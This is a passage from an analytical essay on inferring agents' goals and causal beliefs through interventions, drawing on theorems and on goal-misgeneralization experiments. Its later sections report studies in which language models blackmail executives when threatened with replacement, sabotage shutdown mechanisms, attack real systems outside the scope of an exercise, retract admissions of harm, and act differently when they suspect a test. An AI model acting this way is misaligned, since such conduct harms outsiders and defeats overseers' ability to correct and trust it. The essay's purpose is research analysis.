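The changes are *local interventions*, which alter a variable's value by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. Examples are putting the pill on the left or swapping left and right. A *mixture* σ chooses among several local interventions with known probabilities, as in the maze calculation. Let π_σ be the agent's policy under σ, and π*_σ the best possible policy. The agent's regret is at most δ if, for every mixture σ,

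E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ.

Richens and Everitt prove three results:

- If δ = 0, the policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that directly or indirectly affect the utility.
- If δ is small, they determine an approximate model in which each variable's distribution given its direct causes has an error of at most γ(δ). This limit is zero at δ = 0 and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Weak causal links may be missing from the graph.
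- Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies, with regret that grows in proportion to the model's error.

The proof uses the mixtures at which the best action changes, since each one gives an equation for an unknown probability. It starts with the direct causes of the utility and works back to their causes. A single choice between left and right can therefore reveal relations among variables that the agent never observes.

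In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To make good decisions immediately, without experimenting on the patients, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases affect the symptoms.

The theorems need several assumptions besides low regret:

- The observer knows the utility function.
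- The agent's decision doesn't affect any other variable that influences the utility. This excludes the mouse on ice, whose choice affects its position.
- No single policy is best in every environment. Otherwise an agent could succeed everywhere without knowing anything about the environment.
- The model includes all common causes of its variables.
- The agent knows which intervention has occurred. This makes its task easier, so anything it must know in this case it must also know when it has to work out the change for itself.

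The results also hold only for "almost all" environments. They can fail if, for example, a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average.

"Learned a causal model" here means that someone could calculate the model from the agent's policies, not that the agent consults such a model when it chooses. Richens and colleagues make the same point about their own related theorem.

### Agents whose actions change the environment

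Most real agents affect the things they care about. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that adaptable agents must have learned a causal model in this case too. In one of their examples, an AI system controls a sprinkler. It gets a reward if the grass is wet and a penalty for using water, so its best choice depends on the chance of rain.

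The workshop version of their method requires the agent's best policy for every mixture of interventions. The observer must still know the utility function, and must also know in advance which variables the decision directly affects and how. In the sprinkler example, the observer must know how the grass responds to water before using the agent's behavior to learn about the rain.

Richens and colleagues study agents that act in a fixed, fully observed environment and receive many different goals. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that on every goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

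√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The observer gives the agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals, and the agent's first action indicates which it expects to be easier. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and n = 51, for example, the error is at most 0.11. If the agent can pursue only immediate results, its behavior may reveal nothing about P, even if it always acts optimally.

Because few agents are equally good at everything, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) derives separate guarantees for each transition between states. In a simulation with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues' method recovered the transition probabilities with low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

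Success at many goals is weaker evidence of causal knowledge than success under many interventions. Suppose X affects Y within a single time step. An agent can plan perfectly from the probabilities of moving between combinations of X and Y without knowing which one affects the other, but it would need to know this if someone changed X directly. An agent can therefore pursue a wide range of goals in familiar conditions and still respond wrongly when a mechanism changes.

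A variant of the theorem covers false beliefs. If the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is inaccurate. We could in principle use it to tell that a mouse has an outdated belief about the cheese, but only if we already know that the mouse wants the cheese.

### Two medical models with opposite recommendations

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, investigate how well an observer who has seen a system only in ordinary conditions can predict what the system will do after an intervention. They assume that the system maximizes a known utility according to its own world model, and that it is *grounded*, meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in ordinary conditions.

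In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, called A and B here. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1, and a second drug sets it to level 1 in everyone. The table shows which treatments work for each type according to two world models that the AI might have.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Without the drug, both models | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
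|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | Level 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Level 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | Level 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Level 0 | Neither | B | A |
| *Success of A* | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| *Success of B* | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The two models make the same predictions for patients who don't take the drug, and an AI with either model would prefer treatment B for them. When patients take the drug, an AI with model 1 still prefers B, but one with model 2 prefers A. The models differ only on patient types 2, 3 and 5. These patients usually have blood pressure at level 0, so the ordinary data don't show how they respond to treatment at level 1.

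Let Δ be the success rate of B minus that of A when everyone takes the drug, as the AI sees it. Types 1 and 4 together contribute 0.2 to Δ, because B works for both and A works for only one of them. Each of the other three types could contribute anything from −0.2 to 0.2, so Δ can lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8.

Bellot and colleagues call a system *weakly predictable* if an observer can rule out at least one action under every world model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all actions but one. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two actions. The medical AI is neither, because Δ could be positive or negative.

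The behavior would be predictable if more patients already had blood pressure at level 1. These patients now make up 40% of the population, and B's success rate among them is 50 percentage points higher than A's. If they made up 80% and B had the same advantage, they would contribute 0.4 to Δ. The remaining patients could change Δ by at most 0.2 in either direction, so an observer could rule out A. Behavior is therefore easiest to predict when an intervention produces conditions that are already common.

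Observing the system in several environments can narrow the range, while weaker assumptions widen it. If the AI's beliefs about ordinary conditions may be off by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, the lower limit for Δ falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the AI learns that something about a variable has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out any action, whatever the earlier data were. The same is true if the AI's real goal could be anything, but some information about the goal helps a little. If at least 90% of the patients the observer counts as healthy are also healthy by the AI's own standard, Δ must be at least −0.64.

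This is consistent with the theorems about robust agents. An AI that makes good decisions for patients on the drug must know enough about the drug's effects, but an observer who has never seen it treat such patients doesn't know whether it makes good decisions for them. To find out in the way the theorems require, the observer would have to test the AI on patients taking the drug, and would then no longer need to predict what it does.

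### Different rewards that explain the same behavior

Behavior can leave the goal undetermined even if the observer knows exactly how the environment works. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward function from behavior. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited observation of behavior in one environment.

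The mouse on ice illustrates one kind of ambiguity, in which different goals lead to the same behavior. Suppose one mouse gets a reward of 1 for ending up on the right-hand square and 0 otherwise. Another gets 0.75 for setting off to the right and 0.25 for setting off to the left, wherever it ends up. On ordinary ice, both mice receive 0.75 on average for choosing right and 0.25 for choosing left. Both therefore have the same reason to go right, and if they sometimes choose left by mistake because the rewards are close, they should do so equally often.

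Reversing the ice distinguishes the two mice. The mouse that likes the right-hand square should now choose left, while the mouse that likes setting off to the right should continue as before. Repeating the choice on ordinary ice, however many times, wouldn't distinguish them.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can be extreme. They start with any reward function that fits the behavior in the original environment, then change where actions lead. Whatever average rewards one picks for the altered actions, some other reward function fits the old behavior equally well and gives those averages in the new environment. A reward function learned in one environment may therefore be useless in another. The result depends on letting rewards vary with where an action leads, as the first mouse's reward does.

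Another kind of ambiguity is harmless if we only want to know what the agent should do. We can assign each state s a number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Over a long sequence of moves, these additions cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting state. The best policy therefore stays the same wherever the actions lead, so changing where they lead would not distinguish the original reward function from the modified one.

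An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward than a perfect one. A perfect agent's choices show only which actions are best. If an agent chooses worse actions less often when it would lose more reward by them, the frequency of its mistakes also shows how much better the best action is. But using this information requires knowing how the agent's mistakes depend on the rewards.

### What competence has to be assumed

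People don't follow the simple rules that methods for inferring goals usually assume. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that standard models treat people as discounting future rewards at a constant rate, although much behavioral research suggests that the rate is higher over short delays than long ones. An observer using the wrong model may attribute behavior to a person's goals when impatience caused it.

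One could try to learn the person's goals and decision-making together. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that this always allows degenerate solutions if the learning method favors explanations that are simple overall. The underlying difficulty is that different goals can produce the same behavior. A mouse that wants cheese and always takes the best action behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid cheese and always takes the worst action for that purpose. This holds under every possible intervention, so no experiment on their choices can distinguish them.

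The second explanation is implausible for a real mouse, but we rule it out by assuming that the mouse is competent. The reply to the circularity objection therefore succeeds only in part. Interventions can eliminate many combinations of goals and beliefs, but the observer still has to assume something about how the system turns goals and beliefs into actions.

Asking a system about its goals and beliefs would be simpler than inferring them from what it responds to, but its answers are also behavior that has to be interpreted. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI that answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about temperature and rain but not about sunshine. Training may produce an AI that reports what it believes, or one that gives whatever answers the developers would judge to be true. Both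 do perfectly on the questions the developers can check. The paper proves that no training method based on feedback about behavior alone is certain to produce the honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct.

Looking inside the system can help, but it still requires assumptions. Researchers sometimes alter an internal representation of the world and check whether the system acts as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that expecting the system to respond sensibly comes close to assuming that it already has a causal model. Using this test to prove that it has one therefore risks circular reasoning.

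The low-regret assumption has a similar problem when a system has ignored a change. A system with low regret for a given goal responds well to every change that matters much to that goal. If we assume low regret under the change it ignored, we rule out a serious mistake from the start, so the only explanation left is a different goal. The assumption is more useful when applied to conditions where the system performs well. If the mouse reliably finds visible cheese on either side and on both kinds of ice, the simplest explanation is that it wants cheese and can get it. We can then attribute its failure to find hidden cheese to an outdated belief, provided that hiding the cheese didn't also change what the mouse wants.

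## Experiments that change one feature at a time in trained agents

Researchers have tested real trained systems much as proposed for the mouse. They change one feature, leave the rest alone and see whether the behavior changes. The results are fairly easy to interpret for small agents in simple environments. They are harder to interpret for language models, because changing the wording can also change the task.

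### The two maze agents

Déletang and colleagues tested two agents in a T-maze. Agent A had been trained only on the usual pairing of floor and pill, and agent B on all four combinations. To test the pill, the researchers set up the maze with the usual pairing, decided at random whether to move the pill to the other side, and recorded which way the agent went. They tested the floor in a similar way. The table gives their estimates, from 1,000 runs, of how often each agent went to the pill.

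| Situation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pairing, pill on the left | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Usual pairing, pill on the right | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Side set independently, pill on the left | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Side set independently, pill on the right | 47.3% | 99.6% |

Moving the pill from right to left raised agent A's chance of going left by only one percentage point, while changing the floor shifted it by 98 points. For agent B, the pill made a difference of 99 points and the floor a difference of one. (The published figures have agent A going left on grass, although it trained with the pill on the right there. Presumably someone switched the labels.)

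A short calculation shows how much observation alone leaves open. When an experimenter puts the pill on the left, the chance that an agent goes left is

P(left | pill left, sand) · P(sand) + P(left | pill left, grass) · P(grass)

In ordinary mazes, a pill on the left always comes with sand. From watching those mazes, we can learn that P(left | pill left, sand) is close to 1 for both agents, but we learn nothing about P(left | pill left, grass). Each floor appears in half of the mazes, so however many ordinary mazes we watch, the total could be anything from about 50% to about 100%. Agent A is near the bottom of that range and agent B is near the top.

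Moving the pill showed that agent A ignores it, but not what A follows instead. The researchers knew to test the floor because they had built the correlation themselves, and they warn that finding the misleading feature can be much harder. Their experiment tests only whether the agents track a stable cause. It never changed the pills' effect, for example by poisoning them, so agent B's success doesn't show how it would respond to such a change.

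### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

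Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, and more random placement reduced it further. An agent that ignored the coin would have missed it in at most 2% of training levels, but that was evidently enough to change what the agent learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, spread the coins evenly over the last fifth of each training level, and the agent then learned to find coins anywhere. In both cases, the improvement came from ordinary training on more varied data, without any special penalty for relying on unstable features.

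However, how much variation an agent needs depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese could appear in a small region around the corner, the agents still used the corner as a guide. They stopped only when the region was quite large.

Even an agent that can't see coins will run into some of them. The original CoinRun agent reached coins somewhat more often than such an agent would, which might mean that coins weakly influenced it. *CoinRun* (2023) suggests another explanation for a similar advantage of 3.63%, that the agent had only learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

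In training, running right had always led to the wall, so Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable to test whether the agent was running to the right or to the wall. The agent ran through all 114 times it reached the wall. The system also has a *critic*, which estimates future reward and helps train the part that acts. But the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. The two parts therefore responded to different features, so there may be no single answer to what the system as a whole was tracking.

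In another experiment, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data gave no reason to prefer either color or shape. Whether the agent made a mistake depends on whether its designers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things.

The experiment that came closest to changing which action is best used a game with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. The reward rule was the same, but the agent didn't respond to the change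 in the value of an additional key.

### Replacement and shutdown

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested language models as agents by putting them in charge of email at a fictional company. It varied two features separately: a conflict between the company's plans and the goal it had given the model, and a threat to replace the model. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 96% of trials in one version with both features present, and the blackmail disappeared when both were removed. Some models also used blackmail under the threat of replacement alone, and explicit instructions against such behavior didn't reliably prevent it.

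Replacing a model with one that has different aims would affect whether the original goal is achieved, so under the causal criterion the threat of replacement matters to a model pursuing that goal. This doesn't make blackmail an acceptable response. If the replacement would pursue the same goal equally well, the threat makes no difference to the goal, and a model that still reacts to it must be responding to something else or must not believe what it has read.

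How strongly the prompt emphasizes the goal may also matter. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind found scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when prompts left out language stressing the goal. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz used no such language and still found models that protected other models from shutdown, so emphasis on a goal can't explain every case.

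Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave models simple tasks during which they learned that their machine might shut down before they finished. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to complete the task.

One explanation is that the instructions were ambiguous, because they told the model to finish a task and to allow shutdown without specifying which took priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that shutdown had priority. Palisade tried a series of wordings, from a polite request to a demand that shutdown take priority over "literally any other instruction." According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning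 models*, clearer instructions reduced resistance, but OpenAI's models often still disobeyed. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance rate from 93% to 97%. Ambiguity seems to explain Gemini's behavior much better than Grok's.

Unlike changing the floor of a maze, these changes of wording should affect a model's behavior, because telling it that shutdown comes first gives it information about what its users want. A cleaner example of a feature that shouldn't matter is where the instruction appears. Developers usually put standing instructions in the *system prompt* and individual requests in the user prompt. The system prompt normally has more authority, so moving the shutdown instruction there should, if anything, make models more obedient, but they were consistently less likely to obey it there.

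It would be useful to vary whether the shutdown is permanent. A model that pursues only its current task has no reason to treat a permanent shutdown differently from a temporary one that also prevents it from finishing, but a model with a survival drive does. A mailing-list summary of Palisade's work, *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior*, reports that models resisted more when told they would never run again, but it gives no rates. This is weak evidence for a survival drive, and the added statement may have changed how models understood the rest of the prompt.

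### Real targets that models called simulated

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines several cases from 2026 in which language models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to retrieve a secret, called a flag, from a target computer. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error let them reach and attack systems outside the exercise.

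To find out why, Anthropic replayed parts of the transcripts with one piece of information changed. The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and for an internal research model, which had broken into unrelated systems.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Engaged the company's system in 69% of replays |
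| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal model | None | Backed off within ten turns in 5.5% of replays |
| Internal model | Company details made to look fake | 0% |
| Internal model | A statement in its reasoning that the target was real | 100% |
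| Internal model | A statement in its reasoning that the internet was simulated | 0% |

These replays help show whether a missing drive, a different goal or a false belief was responsible. Opus 4.7 already described its target as real and was mistaken about permission, so it is unsurprising that more evidence that the target was real had little effect. The internal model always backed off once its own reasoning stated that the target was real, which suggests that its main problem was failing to conclude this from the evidence.

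The behavior of Claude Mythos 5 is harder to explain by a false belief. The researchers added signs that the internet was real just as the model was about to commit to a plan to publish malicious software on a public site. The share of replays in which it said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, as often as before. However, the model could say the internet might be real without believing it. When one line stated that the site was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the software by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

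The model also responded to how recently it had seen an instruction, which shouldn't matter because the instruction applied equally in every case. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, in 55% with one turn in between, and in 40% with three.

Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in tests where the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it targeted a real person who maintained public software and had nothing to do with the exercise.

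Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed that case with simulated tools. They made up to 16 edits to the summary that the model relied on for its earlier work, to indicate that the maintainer and the internet were real. After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three replays out of 25. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

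Anthropic stopped the upload with one line, while 16 edits made no difference in AISI's experiment. This may be partly because Anthropic's line was in the latest output, whereas AISI's edits were in a long summary containing contradictory statements. But the replays started from different attacks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

### Should it matter that the target is simulated?

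An attack on a simulated person harms nobody, so replacing a real target with a simulated one changes the action's consequences, whereas replacing sand with grass does not. An evaluator may still regard signs of a simulation as a nuisance, because the test is meant to show how the model would act in reality.

Suppose an attack always produces the flag, which is worth 1, and attacking a real target also does harm worth −100. If the target is real with probability p, the average value of attacking is 1 − 100p, so stopping is better whenever p is above 1%. If the harm is given no weight, attacking is always better, so whether the target is real doesn't matter.

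Either reading of the causal criterion therefore gives an answer only after someone specifies the goal:

- **Stability reading.** If the goal is only the flag, an attack that works equally well in both settings has a stable relation to success, and realism is irrelevant. If the goal includes avoiding harm, realism belongs in the model as a cause of the outcome.
- **Mechanism-change reading.** Moving from a simulation to the real internet changes the effects of an attack. It calls for a new policy if the goal gives enough weight to harm, but not if only the flag counts.

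In five places, Mythos 5 reasoned that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. If only the flag mattered, that would be a good reason to ignore whether the environment was real. But none of the five steps was itself harmful, so they don't prove that the model was indifferent to harm.

Its answers about probability are more informative. When Anthropic's researchers asked at one point how likely the target was to be real, Mythos 5 answered 5%. At that probability, attacking would be worth −4 on the numbers above. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. When researchers questioned it this way, it withdrew its admission in 56% of the cases where it had admitted some chance of harm, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

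A model that holds back against real targets and attacks simulated ones may be acting consistently on a single goal. In Anthropic's fully simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. This test can't show whether they would have stopped if the target had been real, or whether they would have called a real target simulated, as their predecessor did.

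AISI's larger test has the same difficulty. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate was 60% for Mythos 5, 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and at most 1% for the other four. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may not indicate what it would do on the real internet. The attacks were still out of scope, which would be a reason not to carry them out even in a simulation.

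The stated reasons for holding back also differed. Opus 5's were mainly harm or the limits of the task, while Mythos 5's were mainly practical obstacles. Removing an obstacle would make an attack more likely to succeed but no less harmful, so one would expect Mythos 5 to attack more often and Opus 5's behavior to stay mostly unchanged.

### Being in a test

Being in a simulation and being in a test are different features, although they often occur together. A system can be tested while it works on real computers, and a simulation can run without anyone assessing the system's behavior. The table shows how two agents with different goals might respond to a chance to get the flag through a harmful attack.

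| Situation | Wants the flag without real harm | Wants the flag and a good evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Real target, evaluation | Holds back | Holds back |
| Real target, no evaluation | Holds back | Attacks |
| Simulated target, evaluation | Attacks | Holds back |
| Simulated target, no evaluation | Attacks | Attacks |

The first agent responds only to whether the target is real, and the second only to whether there is an evaluation. The evaluation is part of what causes the outcome the second agent pursues, so the evaluation cue is substantive for that goal under the causal criterion. Evaluators who call this cue a nuisance are judging it by a different goal, the one they want the agent to have.

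Few published experiments vary the cue alone. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, as peralice acknowledges, and covers a single task. The added sentence may also have suggested to the model that its users cared how it solved the problem, as a clearer shutdown instruction does. Comparing its effect with that of a sentence that asks for an honest solution without mentioning testing would help separate these explanations.

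Anthropic found a related effect in Mythos 5's answers about its own actions. The model admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question came with a promise that the answer would be a private note, even though who reads the answer doesn't affect whether the computers are real.

Recent models consider much more often whether they are being tested, which makes their better behavior difficult to interpret. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its runs. The newer Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked much less. They may attack less because they are better behaved or because they are better at recognizing tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't determine how much each contributed. These counts rely on the models' written reasoning, which monitoring systems also review. UK AISI's *How AI systems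 are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Anthropic's audits look for test awareness inside the model as well as in its written reasoning. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the behavior changed, or even in which direction. An experiment that changed the cues suggesting a test and measured the model's response could show this, but the rate of awareness alone does not.

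In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks its models to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested. cheema quotes its advice that it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real." This is a reason for consistency even though simulated and real harm differ. In the calculation above, following this advice means never letting p fall below some minimum. If the harm is 100 times as bad as the flag is good, any minimum above 1% rules out the attack in every environment, but the model also misses some flags in exercises that really are simulated.

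That drawback is easier to accept if the model is bad at telling simulations from reality. Anthropic showed each output from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.
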